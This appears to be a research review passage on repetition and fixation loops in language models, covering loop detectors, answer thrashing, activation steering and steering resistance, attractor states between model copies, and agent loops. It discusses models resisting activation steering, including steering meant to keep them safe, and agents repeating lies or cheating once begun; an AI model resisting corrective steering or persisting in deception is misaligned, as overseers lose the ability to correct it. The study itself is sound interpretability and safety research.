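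In tests on eight models under greedy decoding, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before exact repetition began. It caught them an average of 37 to 51 sentences early, depending on the model, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal responses. When the total did not have to stay high for several sentences, the detector caught 72% to 86% of loops but raised false alarms in 40% to 62% of normal responses.

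The first set of false-alarm rates, which Duan and colleagues call low, would be a serious problem in ordinary use. On a set of graduate-level questions, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model fell into statement loops in 6% of its responses at a temperature of 0.6. If the detector performed as it did on LoopBench, it would give about 44 correct early warnings and 226 false alarms per 1,000 such responses. Some of the warnings counted as correct may also be false alarms in responses that happened to loop much later.

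The choice of r may contribute to the problem. If r equals the average normal score, normal sentences raise the total about as much as they lower it. The total then has no steady tendency to return to zero and can drift upward in a long response that never loops. Setting r between the normal and looping averages would make the total tend to fall during normal text, but it would also slow detection.

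The researchers also tried to interrupt loops by inserting an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer" after 20 repetitions in a number loop or three in a statement loop. Within 4,000 tokens, the models finished their reasoning in 58% to 80% of the number loops and 58% to 82% of the statement loops, depending on the model. Acting on early detection raised the figures for statement loops by 2 to 8 percentage points, or one to four responses out of 50 per model. The researchers did not report whether the answers were correct. After a false alarm, the instruction could cut off sound reasoning.

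### Answer thrashing

A model can also identify its own repetition without any outside signal and still fail to stop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on that model's abilities and safety tests, describes a case it calls answer thrashing. During training, the model calculated the area of a triangle as 24 but stated the answer as 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrected itself and then wrote 48 again. After several more attempts, it attributed the problem to a demon. Its final response derived 24 but gave the answer as 48.

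The correct answer was 24, but a labelling error in the training data rewarded 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with such errors. Researchers traced the source of 48 with an attribution graph, which shows how internal features contribute to an output. The graph led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. They also used an activation oracle, which translates activations into words. For one token of the problem statement, it produced "the standard answer is 48".

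This evidence suggests that the first 48 came from memory, not from a loop. A constant tendency to give the memorised answer could also explain the later errors. If the model had an 80% chance of writing 48 on each attempt, regardless of earlier failures, it would fail five times in a row 33% of the time. Reinforcement may strengthen this tendency, because each failed correction leaves another 48 in the context for the model to copy.

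In either case, noticing the error is not enough to correct it. The comment "I keep writing 48" changes the context, but it leaves the memorised answer in place and adds another copy of the wrong number. Similarly, in the truth-teller puzzle, "I'm at a loss" became part of the repeated passage. A model escapes only if recognising the problem changes the next-token distribution enough for a different continuation to be selected.

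Anthropic found several emotion-related SAE features active during thrashing, including one for panic and anxiety and another for self-deprecating remarks about mistakes. A frustration feature was active in some cases of thrashing, and also when the model got stuck on an integral and its algebra kept reducing to I = I. The panic feature was also active in many long responses that expressed no distress, so it does not identify thrashing by itself.

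Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports thrashing in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered and completed its task or gave the correct response. Occasionally it stopped and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list. Anthropic had first attributed thrashing to incorrect labels, but it later found thrashing on variable names in code as well and concluded that many kinds of memorised sequences can cause it.

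The researchers averaged activations over 40 examples from Mythos Preview. Representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong word, stayed high during the failed corrections and returned to normal when it recovered. Representations of "safe", "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern. This timing links the representations to the episode but does not show that they prolong it. Testing this would require changing the representations and measuring whether the model recovered sooner.

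Anthropic also describes a longer reasoning loop that did not involve a memorised wrong word. Mythos Preview was asked to prove an inequality that could not be proved from the information given. Here, too, the model quickly identified the gap in the problem, but it kept trying after saying it was giving up. It then tried to prove only a trivial case, went over this approach 56 times, and confidently presented an incorrect proof.

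Later system cards track related behaviour during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 counts responses in which the model commits to an answer and then changes it at least ten times. The rate never exceeded 4%, whereas it had passed 10% early in the later training stages of Claude Opus 4.8. In one case, Opus 5 changed its answer 30 times on a probability problem with two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. This differs from thrashing because the model could not settle on an answer, whereas in the triangle problem it had reached one and failed to write it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that expressions of distress during training were slightly less frequent than in other recent models, but distress is a much broader category than thrashing.

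Thrashing may not require a memorised sequence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports similar behaviour in tests of early versions of a safeguard meant to limit help with building advanced language models. These versions altered the model's capabilities while it was running, which caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress, and the company later replaced it with a system that passes such requests to a less capable model.

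## Forcing a topic with steering, and how models recover

In answer thrashing, a memorised answer seems to push a model toward the same mistake on every attempt. Activation steering lets researchers create a similar push, choose its topic and strength, and observe whether the model recovers.

### Golden Gate Claude

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One of them activated on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, in English or several other languages, and on pictures of it.

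To raise this feature, the researchers split the activations x at each token position into the part that the autoencoder could rebuild and a leftover error. They set the bridge feature to a fixed value in the rebuilt part, added the error back and passed the result to the later layers. If the feature's natural activity is f, its direction is d and the chosen value is c, this replaces x with

x + (c − f)d.

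When c was ten times the feature's highest activity in the autoencoder's training data, Claude described itself as the bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that steering usually needed values outside the normal range, perhaps because related features tend to activate together and the researchers raised only one.

Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to most questions. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had not told the model to talk about the bridge or trained it to.

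These answers show topic fixation, but they do not establish a fixation loop. The steering acted from the first token of every answer, so it could make the model mention the bridge without any earlier mention. Earlier mentions may have encouraged later ones, but the demonstration did not measure that effect.

### Why strong steering degrades text

With a feature set to about 100 times its highest normal activity, Claude typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains how this can happen. The paper covers the simplest form of steering, which changes an activation h to h + αv, where α is the strength. The vector v is the average activation for texts about a concept minus the average for other texts.

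They begin with a simplified model whose logits depend linearly on its activations. Steering then adds αM(z) to the logit of each token z, where M(z) is larger for tokens that are more typical of the concept. The new probability of z is proportional to

p(z)·exp(αM(z)),

where p(z) is its probability without steering. Suppose the next word would normally be "money", with M = 0, and the alternatives are "crossing", with M = 1, and "bridge", with M = 2.

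| Strength α | "money" | "crossing" | "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the current distribution. Stronger steering raises that average, so the probability of "crossing" peaks at 32% near α = 2.25, then falls as "bridge" becomes more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that steering has a useful middle range, where words related to the concept are likely but the model still has several to choose from.

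Real transformers also rescale their activations to a standard size before computing the logits, so when αv is much larger than h, the rescaled activations depend almost entirely on v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the steering strength grows, the next-token distribution approaches the same limit for every prompt. In their tests on eleven models, the most likely tokens under very strong steering toward joy included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter". For some concepts and strengths, a punctuation mark became the most likely token instead, and the output broke down.

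Extreme steering can therefore produce text that looks like a verbatim loop without any feedback from earlier copies. If the next-token distribution no longer depends on the context, replacing those copies with other text would not make another copy less likely.

Weak steering also raises the average loss on ordinary text. In the simplified model, the increase grows with the square of the steering strength near zero, so halving a small strength cuts the increase to about a quarter. The tested models showed the same U-shaped loss curve around zero strength.

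### The outside push and the effect of the text

At moderate strengths, the steering and the text in the context can both favour the topic. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured the two effects together. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 earlier answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They also steered the model toward or away from that persona. The log-odds of an answer that fitted the persona closely followed

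am + b + γNˢ,

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the context and b is the model's starting tendency. The constants a and γ set the size of each effect, and s is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and s = 0.5. Without steering, it takes 36 examples for the persona's answer to become as likely as the alternative. At a steering strength of 1 it takes 16, and at a strength of 2 it takes 4. A small change in steering can therefore greatly change how many examples are needed.

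The researchers supplied all the examples, so the experiment did not test feedback from the model's own output. If the off-topic sentences a steered model writes have the same effect, the steering would start the topic and each new sentence would raise N. Switching the steering off would remove am but leave γNˢ, so any remaining fixation would have to come from the text. In the example with 16 sentences, the probability of the persona's answer would then be 12%, compared with 0.2% without such sentences in the context.

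The method used for Golden Gate Claude holds the bridge feature at a fixed value, so earlier mentions of the bridge cannot raise that feature further in that layer. Those mentions could still reinforce the topic through other features or through attention heads that copy from the context.

### Models that stop and return to the question

Off-topic text can also help end a fixation, because it clashes with the question. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although it also brought in Snell's law, a law of optics. The steering stayed on throughout. McKenzie and colleagues call such recovery endogenous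 steering resistance (ESR).

They tested five models on 38 practical questions, such as how to add fractions or fold a fitted sheet. For each question, they picked SAE features at random, excluding the 100 most active in normal answers to it. Where the features had labels, they also excluded the more abstract half, because models have trouble recognising abstract steering as abnormal. They added a fixed multiple of the chosen feature's direction at every generated token. A repetition penalty of 1.1 reduced the verbatim loops that strong steering can cause.

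Claude 4.5 Haiku judged the responses. It split a response into separate attempts only where the model explicitly started over, for example with "Let me try again", and scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for answering the question and avoiding the steered topic. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each feature until first attempts averaged about 30. Without steering, the models averaged between 87.8 and 91.8. The ESR rate is the share of all responses in which the model started over and its last attempt scored higher than its first, by any margin.

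Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and about half of these restarts improved the response (3.8% of all steered responses). Llama-3.1-8B and the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 started over in at most 1.2% of responses, and all had ESR rates below 1%. No model started over in any of 7,892 responses without steering. Llama-3.3-70B also had the highest rate under each of four other judge models.

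The effect does not depend on SAE features. Llama-3.3-70B had an ESR rate of 3.6% (95% confidence interval 2.0% to 6.5%) when steered with vectors made from the activations for random Wikipedia article titles, though this figure comes from only 278 responses.

Models recovered only within a narrow range of steering strengths. In a separate test that applied the same strength to every feature, successful restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering turned the output into repetition. This fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' account, since a model can return to the question only if the question still affects its next token.

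The gap between Llama-3.3-70B and the other models may be due to size, architecture or training, and five models from two families are too few to tell which. The choice of layer may also have widened the gap. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 because this produced clearer recoveries, although the model's autoencoder came from layer 50.

The ESR rate also does not count cases where a model returns to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that rated any shift back toward the question from 0 to 10. In a check of 40 responses, a human reader gave those the judge had rated 8 or higher an average of only 3.3. Some had never gone off topic, so the team did not use this judge for its results. Silent recovery may be common in the smaller models too, but the study cannot measure it.

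### What the text explains

A model might start over because it detects either the disturbance in its activations or the off-topic text it has already written. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues began new replies with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses, a method called prefilling, and had the model continue without steering.

The model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of these replies, depending on the length of the prefix, but in only 2% to 3% of replies to the same questions under continuous steering. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering seems to make one less likely. About 95% of the restarts without steering improved the answer, compared with about 50% of those with steering. The comparison is somewhat rough because the team had not kept the steered counts for each prefix length.

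Once a model has written a few relevant sentences, those sentences might keep it on topic by themselves. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 cases in which Llama-3.3-70B had recovered under steering. For comparison, they gave the steered model an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length as the corrected part of the original response and let it continue. The table shows the relevance of the resulting text, measured on a different scale from the one used for separate attempts.

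| Text scored, with steering active | Average score |
|---|---|
| Response without a prefix | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an ordinary on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| Text after the model's own correction | 54.5 |

The ordinary passage produced slightly less than half the improvement that followed a natural correction. McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest. The specific wording of a correction may be stronger context than other relevant text, the correction may engage other mechanisms in the network, or the model may use the disturbance itself as a clue to what to avoid.

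Two features of the experiment could also explain part of the difference. The 447 cases included only recoveries that had raised the score, whereas the continuations of ordinary passages were not selected for success. The repetition penalty may also have contributed. After a natural correction, it makes the off-topic words less likely because they are already in the text, but after an ordinary passage it would mostly penalise words that belong to the answer. Repeating the comparison without the penalty and including failed corrections would give a better estimate of how much resistance the text doesn't explain.

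### Features that contribute to restarts

McKenzie and colleagues looked for SAE features that distinguish on-topic from off-topic answers. They paired the 38 questions with their correct answers, shuffled the answers to create mismatched pairs, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two sets. They set these features to zero while steering Llama-3.3-70B. As a control, they did the same with three random sets of 26 features with similar activity. The table also includes a test in which they added a prompt instruction to return to the question whenever the model noticed it was straying.

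| Condition, with steering active | Started over | Started over and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the selected features cut the share of responses with repeated attempts by 25% and barely changed the quality of first attempts. Removing the random sets caused no reduction, which suggests that the selected features contribute to restarts. But most restarts remained, so these features are at most part of the mechanism.

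It is also unclear what the features represent. Their automatic labels include both hesitation markers and formal acknowledgments in academic texts. Eighteen were more active in mismatched pairs and eight in correct ones. If the features only detected off-topic text, removing the eight should have had little effect, but on 20 new questions, removing them reduced recoveries about as much as removing the eighteen did. That test included few recoveries, however. Removing all 26 features lowered the ESR rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from about 12 responses to 9.

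In 146 successful recoveries, the features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers that never needed correction. The comparison answers contained no off-topic text, so this difference does not show that the features' activity predicts a restart. A better comparison would be with responses that went off topic and stayed there.

### Using a model's own recovery to break loops

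Suppressing repetition features removes something that helps sustain a loop. ESR suggests another approach, strengthening whatever helps a model leave the loop. The instruction in the prompt raised the rate of successful restarts almost fourfold without access to the activations, though about 85% of responses still had no successful restart. The model made many more attempts, but the share that helped stayed near half.

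Training had a similar result. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples in which a response strays, admits the mistake and answers the question. They trained only on the part from the admission onward, so that the model would not learn to stray. With more of these examples in the training data, the model started over more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped did not rise. They tried only one training method and did not steer the model during training, so other methods might still make its restarts more successful.

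The prefilled replies most closely resemble ordinary topic fixation, because only the text pushed the model toward the wrong subject. Restarts in those replies were uncommon but nearly always worked. This suggests that prompting a restart, perhaps when a detector finds a loop, could be enough to break a fixation that only the text sustains. A restart is less likely to work while something inside the model keeps pushing it toward the same output, as a memorised answer may do in answer thrashing.

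More restarts could also cause new loops. In reasoning models, words such as "Wait" and "But" often come just before a line of reasoning that the model has already tried. A model that learns to restart more often without learning to do better afterwards might repeat the cycle. The ESR experiments used models without special training in long reasoning, so they do not show how large this risk is.

The same resistance could weaken steering that is meant to help, such as steering that keeps a model close to its normal persona. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot tell helpful steering from harmful steering. They tested only steering toward irrelevant topics, and a model may resist less when steering changes its tone or caution without making the answer visibly wrong.

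## Loops of topic and action in long conversations and agent runs

In a long conversation or agent run, whole messages, commands and results go back into the model's context. A model that keeps returning to one subject or action may be responding to its own earlier output, but it may also have a strong default that would cause the same repetition without that output.

A simple formula separates the two. Suppose a model talks with a copy of itself, and let xₙ be the strength of some tendency, such as talk of consciousness, in the nth message. If each message depends on the one before it,

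xₙ₊₁ = b + g·xₙ,

where b is the model's default and g is the share that carries over from the previous message. With g between 0 and 1, the tendency settles at b/(1 − g). A default of 10 with no carry-over ends at 10, and so does a default of 1 with g = 0.9. They respond differently if someone replaces a message with a neutral one, where x = 0. The first conversation is back at 10 in the next message, while the second needs seven messages to get halfway back.

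### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping (2026) came close to this test in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* by replacing one of the speakers. They compared seven models in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one speaker supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The speakers were either two copies of one model (self-play) or two different models (mixed play).

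Ko and Geiping turned each response into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. They subtracted the average embedding for the topic. Self-play debates started close together, and each model's debates moved toward a different region. This also happened when both speakers had a neutral role. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

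Their numerical test of separation is weaker than it looks. It takes the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour, and divides it by the model's own spread, the average squared distance of its endpoints from their centre. Every model scored above 1, with values from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping treat this as evidence of separate regions. However, the formula works out to

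1 + (neighbour's spread + squared distance between centres)/(own spread),

which can never be below 1. Two models with exactly the same endpoints would score 2.

The models' behaviour is better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge model rated Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.331 and Qwen 3.5 at 0.116 for commenting on the conversation itself. The method subtracts each topic's average, so it reveals habits that persist across topics but cannot show whether model or topic matters more.

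Mixed play brought the speakers closer together. Ko and Geiping measured this as

C = 1 − (distance between endpoints in mixed play)/(distance in self-play).

The 17 pairs converged by 23.6% on average. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano converged by 68.0%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly farther apart (−1.3%). Influence was also uneven. Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners, and they commented more on the conversation when debating with it.

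A partner's text therefore affects where a model ends up. In self-play that text is the model's own, so this is evidence of feedback. The simple formula gives a rough estimate of the feedback's size. If two models have different defaults but the same g, then C = 2g/(1 + g). The average C of 23.6% corresponds to a g of about 0.13, which would amplify a default by only 15%. For the pair with the strongest convergence, g is about 0.52, which would double the default. These figures are probably too low, because random differences between endpoints reduce C. They also leave out each speaker's own earlier turns, which stay in the context in both settings.

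### Conversations without a task

The best-known case of two copies settling into a pattern comes from Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic named it the "spiritual bliss" attractor in its May 2025 system card. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out*, quoting the company's assessment, reports that Anthropic gave the copies open prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and that they soon turned to consciousness and related questions in 90% to 100% of conversations. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* says the conversations then moved to spirals of gratitude, and later to something like spiritual bliss.

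In April 2026, Anthropic published counts for newer models, based on 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Bliss endings disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward, and other endings took their place.

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
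| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular discussion of being unable to conclude | 55% |

The topics changed too. Consciousness dominated 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself. It also tended to do this in Ko and Geiping's debates, where the prompts were very different, so the habit looks like a default.

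Experiments in early 2026 extended the comparison to other companies' models, again with 30 turns and five open prompts. Copies of GPT-5.2 drifted toward designing systems and writing code, Grok 4.1 Fast drifted toward strings of invented words, and Claude models drifted toward stillness and silence. A prompt that forbade GPT-5.2's usual subjects only delayed the drift, and by turn 22 the copies were building a branching decision system. When the prompt also told them to talk about climbing, they stayed on the topic but analysed it like engineers tracing a chain of failures.

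The same experiments used Olmo, a family of open models with published checkpoints, to see when in training such patterns arise. Early in supervised fine-tuning, an Olmo 3 reasoning model repeated bullet points about safety policy. By step 6,000, all five of its conversations had become exact two-message cycles. In a related Olmo model, preference training replaced empty assistant phrases with coding tutorials and stories that progressed. Early in reinforcement learning, the reasoning model discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300 four of its five conversations had turned into calm, meditative text.

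Five conversations per checkpoint are too few to estimate rates, but they suggest that training determines which pattern appears. One hypothesis is that a long conversation between copies is so unlike the training data that the model repeats itself as it did before chat training. This could explain the results from early checkpoints, but it fits the meditative text less well, because such text became more common late in training.

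### Three explanations

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that tiny biases accumulate when a model's output is fed back to it. If training made Claude friendly and open-minded, with a slight leaning toward spiritual subjects, two copies would strengthen that leaning in each other. In the simple formula, this is a small b with a g close to 1. The gradual stages of the bliss conversations fit this account. Ko and Geiping found that the opinions of speakers with neutral roles settled at stable positions instead of becoming ever more extreme. This result rules out only the strongest version of the account, runaway growth, because a g below 1 would also produce a stable level.

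Another explanation is the lack of a task, which would supply new material and a natural place to stop. Anthropic found that some copies invented a small project, such as writing a sonnet together, but the structure faded within a few turns and they tried to end the conversation or drifted into loops. Yet Ko and Geiping's speakers had a topic and usually a side to defend, and their debates still ended in ways typical of the model. The lack of a task may therefore let a conversation run out of new material without determining how it ends.

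Many of the newer endings could come from a habit of closing politely. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview also tends to wind down conversations with people earlier than they expect. When two copies talk, each goodbye prompts another, and the software keeps the conversation going until the 30 turns are over. In one conversation, a copy promised to let the other have the last word, the other thanked it and accepted, and the farewells continued. The setup is partly responsible for these loops, much as Roush and colleagues made loops more common by forcing models to keep writing fiction.

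These explanations are compatible, but two changes to the experiment could help separate them. Researchers could let either copy end the conversation, which would show how many loops depend on the forced turns. They could also replace a run of farewells with an equally long stretch of ordinary discussion. If the copies then kept talking normally, the farewells had been sustaining the loop, but if they soon started saying goodbye again, a default would be the better explanation.

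### Semantic collapse with fixed weights

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied much longer conversations. They placed three copies of a model in a shared space without a task and let them interact for 1,000 rounds. They did this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The weights never changed, so any narrowing had to come from the models' existing tendencies and the text in their context.

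The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning changed little. Kong and colleagues embedded the text in blocks of ten rounds and measured the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between blocks. The last 500 rounds averaged a distance of only 0.192 from the first ten rounds. They call this pattern semantic collapse.

A small distance from the start could mean that the conversation narrowed or that it was narrow from the beginning. The Vendi score helps distinguish these cases by estimating how many different meanings a set of texts contains, as a share of the number of texts. It ranges from 1/n when all n texts are identical to 1 when they are all different. The score fell by just 0.020 from the early to the late phase (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038). In a separate comparison on matched topics, Reddit discussions scored 0.313 higher than model text. The two tests divided the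 text differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the difference from human discussion was probably there from the start.

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, usually with three runs of 200 rounds per condition. The table gives the most informative ones.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| One model continuing its own text | Distance from the start still rose early and then slowed |
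| Different models in one group | No reliable gain in semantic diversity |
| No long-term memory | More varied vocabulary, less varied meaning |
| Temperature raised from 0 to 2 | Up to 36 times the vocabulary, but often incoherent text |
| Steering against excessive agreement | 58% less bias toward compliance, no reliable gain in diversity |
| Random disturbances every 30 rounds | Fluctuations, but no lasting divergence |
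| Reinforcement learning for diversity | Larger differences between runs, because each repeated different nonsense |

The single-model test shows that the pattern does not require several speakers, and the steering test makes it unlikely that excessive agreement is the main cause. However, with so few runs and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit from some of the changes.

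Kong and colleagues suggest that the cause is feedback that reinforces whatever has dominated the conversation so far. Their most direct evidence comes from running transcripts through Llama-3-8B and examining its induction heads. In 759 cases where these heads could copy an earlier continuation, its logit averaged 3.92 higher than that of matched controls, a gap that makes a token about 50 times as likely. The copying also grew slightly stronger as the conversations went on.

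This shows that earlier text makes particular words more likely, but not that the same copying keeps the meaning within a narrow range. If old messages were keeping the range narrow, removing long-term memory should have widened it, but the range shrank. The test covered only one model, and recent messages stayed in its context. On the present evidence, semantic collapse comes largely from models' strong default tendencies, with some feedback from the text.

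### Bug fixes that undo each other

A default can also produce endless cycles of action. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked a model to find and fix bugs in a program. They used 40 submissions to each of 20 programming contest problems, some correct and some not. At each step the model saw only the current code, with no record of earlier versions. Under greedy decoding, each version Cₙ determines the next:

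Cₙ₊₁ = f(Cₙ).

Once any earlier version returns, the same sequence must repeat forever. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed a length from l − k + 1 to l − k and then back. Both times, its explanation supported the version it was removing.

The researchers compared rewriting the whole file with replacing one short passage at a time, and found that single replacements led to many more cycles, and longer ones. They suggest that a model has one preferred way to write a program and can adopt it all at once in a full rewrite, whereas small edits keep conflicting with someone else's design. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and a broken one. The table gives the chance that a step by Gemini repaired an incorrect program or damaged a correct one.

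| Type of edit and original program | Repair | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Single replacement, correct | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| Single replacement, incorrect | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Whole file, correct | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Whole file, incorrect | 10.1% | 7.3% |

If a repair rate α and a damage rate β stayed constant, the share of correct programs would settle at α/(α + β). The rates in the first row give 17%, even if every program started out correct. Only full rewrites of incorrect programs repaired more often than they damaged.

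Wang-Lin and colleagues traced the tendency to edit to a direction in Qwen2.5-7B's activations. They averaged the activations for programs that the model rated over 90% likely to contain a bug, and subtracted the average for programs it rated over 90% likely to be bug-free. Steering against this direction stopped the editing, which preserved every correct program but left every incorrect one broken. Stronger steering against it also made the model accept a program that printed "Hello, Word!" as correct. Steering the other way made it report a bug in a working "Hello, World!" program. The direction therefore controls how readily the model reports bugs, not how well it recognises them.

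The only feedback in these cycles is that each edit creates the code that prompts the next one. The self-reinforcement effect is absent because earlier reversals are not in the model's context and so don't change the likelihood of another.

### Repeated actions in terminal agents

Agents usually do see their history. Keyu Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied loops of identical or equivalent actions in agents that issue commands to a computer, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*. They computed the entropy of each action from its token probabilities. In runs that later looped, this entropy deviated from its normal pattern tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

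Their detector uses the Mann–Whitney U test to compare recent actions with actions from runs that did not loop. The test pairs every recent value with every baseline value and counts how often the recent one is lower. With 10 recent actions and 100 baseline actions, there are 1,000 pairs, and the recent value should be lower in about 500 of them if nothing has changed. A count of 900 would be a strong warning. The baseline is necessary because Yang and colleagues found that entropy also tends to fall during ordinary responses.

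The early fall in entropy is consistent with a gradual build-up of feedback, but the agent may also become more predictable simply because it has run out of good options and has few actions left to try. The computer also contributes, because the same failing command returns the same error message, which then enters the context.

Keyu Duan and colleagues tested two remedies. Adaptive temperature makes the choice of action more random, and summarisation replaces the detailed history with a shorter version. The table shows the share of runs that looped.

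| Agent model | No remedy | Adaptive temperature | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Temperature prevented slightly more loops, but summarisation better preserved the accuracy of strong models. Summarisation also gives better evidence of the cause, because it changes the text of the history but not the task or the state of the computer. The drop in looping therefore suggests that the history itself sustained some of the loops. Most loops remained, either because the summary kept the same mistaken plan or because the model would have chosen the action anyway.

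### What to keep when resetting the context

Clearing the context removes every copy that could reinforce a loop, but it also removes the record of what the agent has tried. The bug-fixing experiments show that a model without any history cannot detect when it is undoing its own edit. A full reset can therefore end a loop sustained by copying but start another in which the model keeps repeating its default behavior.

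A useful summary would therefore keep the facts and drop the repetition. If an agent has run a failing command 30 times, the summary needs only one line stating that the command failed and why. The model could still copy the command from that line, but the self-reinforcement effect is much weaker after one copy than after many.

Software outside the model can handle exact cycles more reliably. It can store a short fingerprint of each version of a file and stop the agent when a version repeats, which would catch a cycle of bug fixes after one full round. Stopping does not show which version is correct, so the software should then run tests or ask a person to choose.

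## Misaligned behaviour that continues once it has begun

An agent can repeat harmful or forbidden behaviour as well as useless commands. The behaviour is a fixation loop if the agent's own earlier output makes it more likely to continue, even when the words and actions differ each time.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

The simplest explanation is that the model copies the pattern of behaviour in its context, as it would continue a list of examples. The model may instead infer what kind of character it is playing. A character who has lied three times will probably lie again, perhaps about something else. Or the model may have a disposition from training that the task brings out, regardless of what came earlier in the context.

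Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by replacing the history while keeping the task the same. The table shows how often the misbehaviour should recur under each explanation, compared with its rate after the original history.

| History placed before the same task | Copying | Inferred character | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions, equally long | Less often | Less often | As often |
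| The same bad actions, attributed to someone else | As often | Less often | As often |
| Different bad actions by the model itself | Less often | As often | As often |

More than one explanation can be true at once. If a model cheats on 5% of tasks after a harmless history and 60% after a bad one, the model's disposition can account for the 5%, and the bad history adds the other 55 percentage points.

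### Errors that make more errors likely

Arithmetic mistakes allow a clean version of this test, though they are not misaligned behaviour. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

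Such a decline can happen without feedback. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, half of all runs are still error-free after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 14 at p = 0.95. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, they wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

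Accuracy fell somewhat even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone had an effect. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in it still lowered their accuracy.

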